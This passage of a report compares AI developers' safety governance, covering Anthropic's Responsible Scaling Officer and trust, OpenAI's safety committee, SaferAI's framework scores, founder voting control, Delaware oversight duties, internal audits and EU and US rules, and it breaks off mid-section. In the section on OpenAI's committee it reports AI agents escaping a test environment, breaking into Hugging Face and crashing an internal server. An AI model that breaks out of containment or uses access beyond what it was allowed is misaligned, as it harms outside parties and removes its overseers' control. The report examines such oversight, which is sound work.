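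The one exception is that the board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway. A report that finds the risk low in absolute terms doesn't need their approval, so managers in a hurry would have a reason to argue that instead. The policy doesn't specify who decides which kind of case a report makes. Interpreting the policy is one of the officer's duties, so the officer may well decide, despite being one of the two people whose decision the board would be reviewing.

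Risk reports come out every three to six months, not with each model. Suppose Anthropic approves a report in March and wants to release another model in May. If the company judges the new model to be significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate risk analysis. If not, the only approval the policy mentions is the officer's. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, who can dismiss the officer, or who stands in when either is away.

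OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's 2025 framework. Under it, staff send test results to a Safety Advisory Group, which judges how dangerous the model's abilities are and how much risk would remain after safeguards, then recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board may reverse that decision. The advisory group can object but can't block a decision, so it resembles a charter company's safety manager more than a captain, who can refuse to go.

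The other three companies' 2025 frameworks are less clear about who makes safety decisions. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, but the third replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Meta's mentions a leadership team and consultation with outside experts "where relevant". xAI's is vague about how the company decides whether to release a model and describes no regular way for test results to reach senior managers. All three companies may have clear internal rules that they don't publish.

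| Company and date of framework | Who reviews the results | Who decides | What the board can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Internal experts and other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Must approve, with the trust, if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks; otherwise hears afterwards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | "Leadership" | A committee may reverse the decision |
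| Google DeepMind, 2025 | An unnamed "governance function" | Unclear | Little or no detail |
| Meta, 2025 | Staff, with outside experts where relevant | A leadership team | Little or no detail |
| xAI, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Little or no detail |

Any chief executive who approves releases is also responsible for getting the product out. At Cohere, a Canadian firm that develops AI for businesses, the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. If the chief scientist also directs the research, as the title suggests, that person judges the safety of models their own staff built.

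### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's policy doesn't name the officer. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already chief science officer. He took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who had held the post while serving as chief technology officer. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Kaplan as chief science officer in its account of the company's 2026 share offering, but doesn't mention the safety post. If he still holds it, one of the two people who rule on a model's risks also helps lead the science behind it.

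He can follow a technical argument without relying on somebody else's summary, and a co-founder is harder for the chief executive to intimidate than a hired manager. But, as at Agnes Water, he is likely to share any mistaken belief his research staff hold about what a model can do.

The post would concentrate authority even if its holder had no other job. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation, approves development and release decisions under it, and receives reports of violations. A charter company would normally divide this work between the director of operations, the safety manager and the compliance monitor. The officer's duties include both making decisions and challenging them, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell which role Anthropic intended.

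Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, kept the post but changed the rules around it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under version 3, Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do. Instead of listing the controls that future models would need, the new version calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control.

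Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It also found fixed lists too rigid for such fast-changing technology. Both points are reasonable, but the change gives more discretion to whoever applies the policy. With a fixed list, an officer or any other reader can check whether an item is missing. Judging whether an argument is strong enough leaves much more room for honest mistakes or wishful thinking.

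The board and the trust may also hear about some decisions later than before. Under the version of the policy in force in 2025, the trust received a release decision and the reports behind it before the company went ahead. The current version requires the chief executive and the officer to share their decision "promptly" after they approve a risk report. They could still share it before a release, but the policy no longer clearly requires them to.

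Under the 2025 version, staff could report a breach anonymously to the officer, or to the board if the report was about the officer. They can now choose between several recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and the board gets a summary every quarter. At least 200 employees must also receive the full risk report, so many informed readers could spot a misleading passage. The policy has no equivalent provision for complaints about the chief executive, although a separate Anthropic reporting procedure may cover them.

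### Twelve frameworks, scored

SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, compared 12 companies' frameworks with practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Its researchers scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 criteria, such as whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. One researcher initially scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance, so a company's total also depends on their judgement.

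The median total was 18%, and the median for governance was 20%. Scores for three of the checks discussed in earlier sections were lower still:

| Company | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee | All governance criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 90% | 35% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% | 10% or less | 16% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 15% |
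| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% or less | 12% |
| Median of all 12 | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 20% |

Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for a dedicated risk executive, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% for a board committee on risk. Companies that did well on one check often did badly on another. Anthropic's framework had a risk officer but no dedicated board committee, and OpenAI's had the reverse. G42, an Emirati company, was the only one with a formal risk committee of managers. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so G42's relatively high scores deserve some caution.

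The scores measure only what each company's framework says. A good internal audit department earns no credit if the framework doesn't mention it, and a promised audit earns full credit even if the company never carries it out. The researchers also didn't score the quality of the processes described. Anthropic's 75% for its officer reflects a detailed description of the job, and doesn't measure how often the officer has said no or whether others complied.

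The study is also out of date for at least one company, Anthropic. It scores Anthropic's May 2025 policy and mentions the 2026 rewrite without rescoring it. The rewrite kept the post of officer, so that score might not change much, but the study gave credit for several commitments that Anthropic has since altered.

A company that matched the best score on each of SaferAI's governance criteria would reach 75%. AI companies have therefore, between them, already written down most of what SaferAI was looking for, which weakens the excuse that nobody knows how to meet the criteria. But some of the best scores came from companies with less capable models, and a promise to stop a dangerous model is easier to make if the company is unlikely to build one soon.

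### Some events that tested the rules

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. xAI did not identify the person, and outsiders' theories about who wanted the change are unconfirmed. If the person was a junior employee, the main fault was probably in the software permissions, but if a senior manager gave the order, better permissions might not have stopped it.

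Two months later xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports its test results, although it had committed to sharing them. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's draft framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, left those limits out and weakened several promises, for example by replacing "would" with "may". xAI may have removed the limits because Grok 4 had exceeded them, or because it had come to think they were badly chosen. In either case, xAI was free to change the standard its own model had to meet.

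In a milder case, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy in 2024 and found several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they might have underestimated what it could do. The company concluded that the lapses had posed minimal risk at most. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

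Testing less often may well have been the right decision, since a thorough test twice a year could reveal more than a hurried one every quarter. But Anthropic itself found the breaches, judged how serious they were and relaxed the rule. Publishing the lapses at least allowed outsiders to disagree. The current policy adds a roughly annual outside review of whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, though not of whether its decisions were sound.

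The 2026 rewrite raised the same problem on a larger scale, because the chief executive and the officer propose changes to a policy that limits their own decisions, although the board must consult the trust and approve the changes. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained changes at other companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions. A good explanation doesn't answer that objection. If a company can withdraw a commitment when it becomes burdensome, others should rely on it less from the start.

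No AI incident appears to have been investigated for management causes as thoroughly as the Lockhart River crash. Most of what outsiders know about these AI cases comes from the companies. The cases show that people could avoid a review or rewrite a standard, but they are much weaker evidence that dividing authority differently would have changed the result.

### Who holds the votes

Frameworks describe who decides on a model, but whoever controls the shareholders' votes may be able to replace those people. Anthropic's arrangements became public because it decided to sell shares on the stock market. In September 2026, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which described them from a copy of the unpublished prospectus. The company's public filing in October confirmed the main points.

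Seven Anthropic founders will belong to Founder LLC, which will own a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. But the trust will choose a majority of the directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, while the special share counts in elections for the rest and in votes on shareholders' proposals.

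Financial Express reports that after the sale each founder will also have 1.6% of the total votes through ordinary shares. Together the seven would own about 22% of the ordinary shares and, with the special share, cast about 61% of the votes. If Kaplan is still the Responsible Scaling Officer, he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, have two of the four votes needed to direct the special share. Outside shareholders could not outvote the founders over a safety decision, whether they thought it too cautious or too reckless.

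Other companies concentrate votes differently. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk alone when it sold shares in 2026, according to The Straits Times. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, answers to its parent company. A non-profit formally controls OpenAI, according to WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. OpenAI's filing for a share sale was confidential, so it gave the public no similar table of votes.

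Much less is known about small developers, because private companies seldom publish who controls them. This matters because a start-up with 20 staff resembles a charter company much more than Anthropic does, and its founder may well be chief executive, head of research and majority owner at once.

### The case for founder control

Founders with secure votes can turn down money. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. Ordinary shareholders might replace a chief executive who delayed a profitable model for six months. The reversal of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 suggests how strong commercial pressure can be.

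Investors sometimes push for more caution. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. The founder's votes protected the company from these shareholders. The case shows that insulation from shareholders can make a company less safe as well as safer, though one case doesn't show whether investors more often push for caution or for risk.

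Voting control also doesn't protect a company from its competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that the business will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Founders who believe that have a strong reason to keep going even if no shareholder can overrule them. They also have a large financial stake, since each founder's shares are probably worth tens of billions of dollars at the expected valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, however.

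Technical knowledge is another argument for leaving founders in charge. A founder who has trained AI models for ten years can often tell whether a test of one is sound, while a director from another industry may not be able to. But knowledge also makes a person harder to contradict, as it probably did with Stockton Rush at OceanGate.

Anthropic has seven founders, which its supporters can argue is safer than having one. That is true if the founders think independently, but they left OpenAI together in 2020, some have known one another for more than a decade, and they have stayed united since. Such a group will catch one member's impulsive decision more easily than a mistaken belief they all share.

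The best argument for a powerful founder is that he or she can stop a release at once, as a charter company's owner can ground the fleet. A company could keep this advantage without letting the founder release a model alone by allowing either of two people to stop a release but requiring both to approve one. Suppose each person would approve 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, both would approve 4% of them. If half of the first person's mistakes come from a belief that the second shares, both would approve 12%.

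Anthropic's rule comes close to this if "the CEO and RSO" means each can refuse. Its protection then depends on how differently the two think, and on whether the RSO could refuse without losing the job.

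## Boards as a check on a dominant chief executive

A safety officer can safely refuse a chief executive only if someone else decides whether the officer stays. In most companies only the board of directors could make that decision, because it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him or her.

### What a board needs

Suppose a company has a founder, 30 staff and five directors. A week before a launch, the head of testing finds that the product fails a safety test, but the founder wants to launch anyway.

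The board can stop the founder only if a director hears about the test from somebody else. The directors must have time to study the result before the launch, and at least one must know enough to tell a real failure from a badly designed test. Three of the five must be willing to vote against a man who may have given them their seats and shares. The board also needs the power to order a delay and to replace him if he ignores the order.

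A founder with most of the shareholders' votes can legally undo the board's checks on his authority. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason. Unless the company's charter forbids it, they can do this in writing, without a meeting. If the board dismissed the founder one morning, he could replace the directors that afternoon, and the new board could reinstate him.

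A chief executive who can replace directors will seldom need to. He usually decides which managers speak to the board, and he can send the directors 300 pages the night before a meeting. He can choose directors who admire him but don't understand the technology, or an expert who helped to build the product. OceanGate's board included such an expert. Paying directors in shares also gives them a reason to want the launch. A separate chair would control the agenda instead of him, but he could replace the chair as well.

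The directors of such a company can still record their objections in the minutes or resign publicly. The charter can bind the founder only by giving someone else a special class of share with the right to elect certain directors. Under Delaware law, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this arrangement.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

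In theory, directors who fail to oversee a company can be made to pay for the resulting damage themselves. Delaware's Court of Chancery described the duty of oversight in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of illegally paying doctors for patient referrals. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the alleged misconduct. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He thought the shareholders would probably have lost, because Caremark had made such an effort, and he approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing.

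Delaware's Supreme Court restated the test in 2006. Shareholders must show that the directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings. Either way, the directors must have acted in bad faith, so carelessness is not enough.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the minutes showed no sign that the board had been told. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

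Blue Bell argued that it had cleaning manuals and outside inspections, and that managers told the board about operations in general. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough to have the case dismissed, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream and the directors had to try to monitor it themselves. The court also doubted the independence of a director who owed his career to the chief executive's family, although he had once voted against the chief executive on whether one person should be both chief executive and chair.

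The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors did not discuss it regularly. They also alleged that after the first crash the board accepted the chief executive's assurances and treated the accident mainly as a public relations problem. The court let the claim against the directors proceed on both parts of the test. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

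Neither ruling established that the allegations were true, and most such claims fail much earlier. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so they must first show that its board can't fairly decide whether to sue. They have to show this before they can question witnesses, so they rely mostly on minutes and other board papers. A board that has a safety committee and receives regular reports will usually win, even if the reports are poor.

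The duty also mainly covers violations of the law, because courts are reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks. Blue Bell and Boeing made products under detailed safety rules, but an AI developer could release a dangerous model without breaking any specific rule, which would make a claim against its directors harder. A solvent company with a single owner has no other shareholder who could sue. For small companies, the cases are probably more useful as a description of what a conscientious board does than as a deterrent.

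### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its committee in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, became chair. The other members were then Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman.

The committee's present powers come partly from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit that controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have objected. OpenAI's signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) contains these conditions, among others:

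- The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
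- The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives any safety information its directors get.
- Within a year, at least one other director of the nonprofit must also stay off the company's board.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.

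Delaware's conditions are similar. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as representing the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". The attorneys general matter to the design because Altman can't dismiss them. California can take a dispute to court, and OpenAI can't end its agreement with the state without the state's written consent.

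Kolter gave the best evidence so far that the committee uses its powers. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a model delay, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened.

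The campaign is more worried about an incident that July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these earlier problems.

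A power to stop releases could not have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could probably have demanded safer tests if it had known of the danger. But the agreement guarantees the chair only the information that reaches the company's directors, and gives him no automatic way to learn of a problem that managers don't report to them. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

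Under the California agreement, the company must provide the nonprofit with staff and access to its models free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit's board apparently has the right to hire such staff, but most of its members also sit on the company's board, so they would be hiring people to scrutinize their own work.

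In September 2026 the committee gained a second AI specialist, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined the nonprofit's board, and if he does not also join the company's board, his appointment appears to meet the condition for a second separate director.

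### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust works mainly by choosing directors. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that the trust elected one of five directors in 2023. Its share of the seats grew in stages, and its appointees became a majority in April 2026 with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

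Under the rules for Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the trust's majority on the board depends on a director it cannot appoint alone. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. The other shareholders elect three more, which in practice means the founders, because their special share carries 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director, and the founders are likely to control the committee. A Reuters article in Hong Kong's *The Standard* reports that Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

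This matters most if the trust loses confidence in the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust can't dismiss him itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The trust's three directors would need a fourth vote, from the seventh director or from someone the founders had elected. If the seventh director sided with Amodei, the trust could not replace that director without the committee's agreement.

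Although the trust's powers are limited, Anthropic's safety policy entitles it to see the risk reports and the internal comments on them, and a few reports need its approval. But it cannot veto changes to the policy, so any objection the trustees may have raised did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic has not announced any case in which the trust refused a report or removed a director.

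Shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement if enough of them vote for it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who worked on the design, presents this power as a check on the trustees and explains that the required majority grows over time. Fortune (2026) reports criticism that investors could use it to end the trust. After the listing, insiders are more likely than investors to use it. According to thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, because employees who pledge shares to charity get extra votes on special matters.

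The founders' special share will eventually expire. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the company takes it back 450 days after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. The trust would keep its right to choose directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. The trust may therefore become a stronger check once the founders have gone, though the current chief executive is one of them.

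### Comparing the two designs

| What a board needs | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Can halt a release; only the full nonprofit board can replace the company's directors | Elects three of seven directors; can withhold approval from some risk reports |
| Information that bypasses the chief executive | Safety information given to the company's directors; staff access if the nonprofit asks for it | Risk reports with internal comments, often after the decision |
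| Time | Part-time members with no known staff | Trustees with senior jobs elsewhere |
| Expertise | Two specialists in AI | Mostly health, security, law and public policy |
| Independence | Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board | Trustees with no financial stake, but founders have a say over the seventh director |

OpenAI's committee has the stronger direct power. OpenAI's rule for directors is also stricter, since Anthropic's directors must balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell how much the rule covers.

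Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the business, but further from its decisions. The company has narrowed that gap with a board committee on safety and risk. According to The Standard, its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience running a company that must prove its products safe before selling them, but neither man is an AI researcher, so they may depend heavily on the staff whose work they review.

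Critics doubt that either body would prevail in a serious conflict. An advocate named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two delays are some evidence that it has, though they may have done OpenAI little harm. The nonprofit's board also dismissed Altman in 2023, but could not make the decision last. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, has praised the new structure. Under questioning in the Musk case, however, he described the company as the part that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", which is hard to reconcile with the conditions OpenAI accepted. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the nonprofit's independence (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

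During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether its chief executive could suddenly lose his job. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, the company's general counsel told them he could not. This was good news for investors, but a board that can never dismiss the chief executive is not much of a check on him. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the design, told TheWrap that such a dismissal could happen.

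More recently, critics have asked whether Anthropic's founders have too much control. The company answers in its filing that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be, and that is a reason to trust these seven people, but a board has to work even if that trust is misplaced.

### A board for a company of ten people

A small company can't afford a trust or a committee of experts, but it can afford one outside director who understands the main danger, such as a retired chief pilot for a charter company or an experienced model tester for an AI firm. At a hypothetical rate of $1,500 a day, the director would cost $27,000 a year for 18 days' work: one day each month and six more for site visits and urgent decisions.

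The outside auditor should send reports to this director and the owner at the same time. Staff need the director's phone number and permission to call without telling anyone. The director should also visit when nothing is wrong, because people are more likely to call someone they have met. Because of what happened at Blue Bell, safety should be on the agenda of every board meeting, and the minutes should record what the directors heard and decided.

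A written list should set out the decisions that the chief executive can't take without the director's agreement. It should be short, and cover only decisions that can wait a day or two:

| Type of decision | Charter company | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead after a failed check | Using an aircraft or pilot despite a serious audit finding | Releasing a model that failed a safety test |
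| Lowering a standard | Relaxing the weather minimums in the manual | Weakening the safety framework |
| Removing a checker | Dismissing the safety manager or auditor | Dismissing the head of safety or outside testers |
| Taking on a new kind of risk | Starting night flights or beach landings | Publishing a model's weights |

The chief executive should still be able to stop any of these without anyone else's approval. If the director is on holiday, the work waits unless the company has named a substitute in advance.

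An owner who agrees to the list may later regret it, so the list needs some protection. If the board consists only of the owner and the outside director, neither can outvote the other. But an owner who holds all the shareholder votes could dismiss the outside director or appoint a third director, unless the charter fixes the board at two and gives someone else, such as an investor or trade association, a special share with the right to elect the outside director. The outside director's veto should cover only the listed decisions, since otherwise a disagreement about a bank loan could paralyse the company.

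Few owners will volunteer for this, but an insurer, a lender or a large customer could make it a condition of doing business. They should also require the company to tell them within a few days if the director leaves, and to let the director explain why. The owner could still force the director out, but the insurer, lender or customer would find out.

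## Audits and legal duties for AI developers

An outside director who visits once a month relies on others to check whether staff follow the rules the board has approved. Large companies usually give that work to internal auditors, who test the company's controls and report to the board rather than to the managers they audit. Banks have long had internal auditors, but most AI developers' safety frameworks barely mention them.

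### What internal auditors would examine

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes audits at three levels. At the model level, an auditor might check whether a test of hacking ability measures what the model can do. A system audit checks the protections around the model, including who can copy its weights and whether the logs record misuse. A governance audit examines who approved a release, what they knew and whether anyone could have stopped them.

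Model audits give the most direct evidence, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings stay valid longer, but they can mislead. Equifax, the credit-reporting company that was hacked in 2017, had risk registers and written procedures but had left known software flaws unfixed. An auditor who read only the procedures might have found little wrong.

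What an auditor can conclude depends on what the company shows them:

| Information | Examples | What an auditor can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who is responsible for a decision |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedure |
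| Technical | Weights, logs, code | Whether model tests and automatic controls work |

Technical information is the most dangerous to share with auditors, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards. Companies can reduce the risk by limiting what auditors see and for how long. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, read some of its models' internal reasoning.

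Companies in most industries audit their highest-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI releases at roughly 110 days, so a developer working at that pace would release three models between yearly audits. They recommend yearly audits as a baseline and more frequent ones after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. A quick review of a new problem takes six to eight weeks.

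The head of internal audit proposes an audit plan, and the board approves it and receives the findings. This protects the auditor only if the board is independent of the founder. Jonas Schuett, an early advocate of internal audit for AI developers, has warned that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

### An audit plan for a small developer

A company can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favour a combination for the largest developers, in which an employee heads internal audit and brings in outside specialists. The employee knows the company and can keep the most sensitive material inside it, while the specialists add skills and credibility.

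A developer with 25 staff can't easily copy this. The people who understand its systems well enough to audit them probably built them. The work is also too much for one person. A sample plan in the paper allows 100 days for auditing a test of dangerous abilities, 100 for the filters that block harmful answers and 80 for incident response. The total is 280 days, more than one employee works in a year.

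A small firm should therefore start with an outside auditor and a much shorter plan. Monzo, a British online bank, took this route. It outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders and did most of it in-house by 2024. In a small AI firm, the outside director should choose the auditor, approve the plan and receive the report. An invented plan might look like this:

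| Subject | What the auditor does | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | Picks two releases, follows each from test results to approval, and interviews anyone who objected | 5 |
| Protection of the model | Tries to copy the weights from a junior employee's account, then checks whether anyone noticed | 4 |
| One safety test | Brings in a specialist to repeat part of it | 6 |
| Report and follow-up | Reports to the outside director and returns after six months to test the repairs | 3 |

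At a hypothetical $2,000 a day, the 18 days would cost $36,000. The main drawback is that outsiders see the company's secrets, so they should read sensitive material on its premises without taking any of it away.

A ready-made package might be cheaper. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes one that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with certification of AI agents and quarterly retesting. Desai heads a firm that sells AI audits, so she would benefit if that market grew. A company that buys such a package should check that it covers release decisions as well as security.

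### What EU rules ask of managers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

The code's eighth commitment divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A board committee or another independent body oversees the work. Executives such as the head of research manage the risks their own activities create. Another executive, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors that risk management. Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole process is adequate. A company can choose a different arrangement, but a company that follows this model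 is presumed to have met the requirement.

These roles resemble those of a charter company's department heads, safety manager and compliance monitor. A risk officer who is also chief science officer, as Anthropic's was in 2024, would not fit the role of compliance monitor.

The code relaxes the model for small and medium-sized companies (fewer than 250 staff under EU law) and slightly larger ones. One board member can replace the oversight committee. The company still needs an executive to monitor the risks, but the code doesn't repeat the ban on that person running research. The board itself can periodically assess the process, without an internal audit department.

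This would work well in a company with an independent outside director. But if the founder is the only director, he could manage the risks, monitor them and assess his own monitoring. EU aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by requiring an independent auditor even for a one-person operator.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar, except that only Illinois requires audits. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on their new models, and tell the state about serious incidents.

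The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves management a lot of freedom. A developer must describe its "internal governance practices", but the act doesn't list any required posts or stop one person from holding several. The developer also writes the framework against which the state will judge it, and can weaken that framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

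The yearly outside audits, which start in 2028, could reveal poorly divided authority. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any significant departures, and assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. The auditor ought to notice if a safety officer can object to a release but is always overruled.

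The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material. The state receives the same redacted version, so officials may find it hard to tell whether a particular cut was justified.

California and Illinois protect staff who report catastrophic risks. The Illinois act protects "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. Large developers there must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

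According to Wilson Sonsini, covered employees in California can sue over retaliation, ask for a court order and recover their lawyers' fees. That would help someone in the position of OceanGate's David Lochridge, if they could afford to pursue the case to the end. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

Two California bills from the 2025–26 session dealt with outside checks on AI companies. As introduced, AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and let the public report misconduct by them. SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection might persuade developers to voluntarily seek certification, but certifiers might also compete for their business by being lenient. Neither bill became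 law in 2025, and in July 2026 California still did not require independent audits of frontier developers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised four layers of control:

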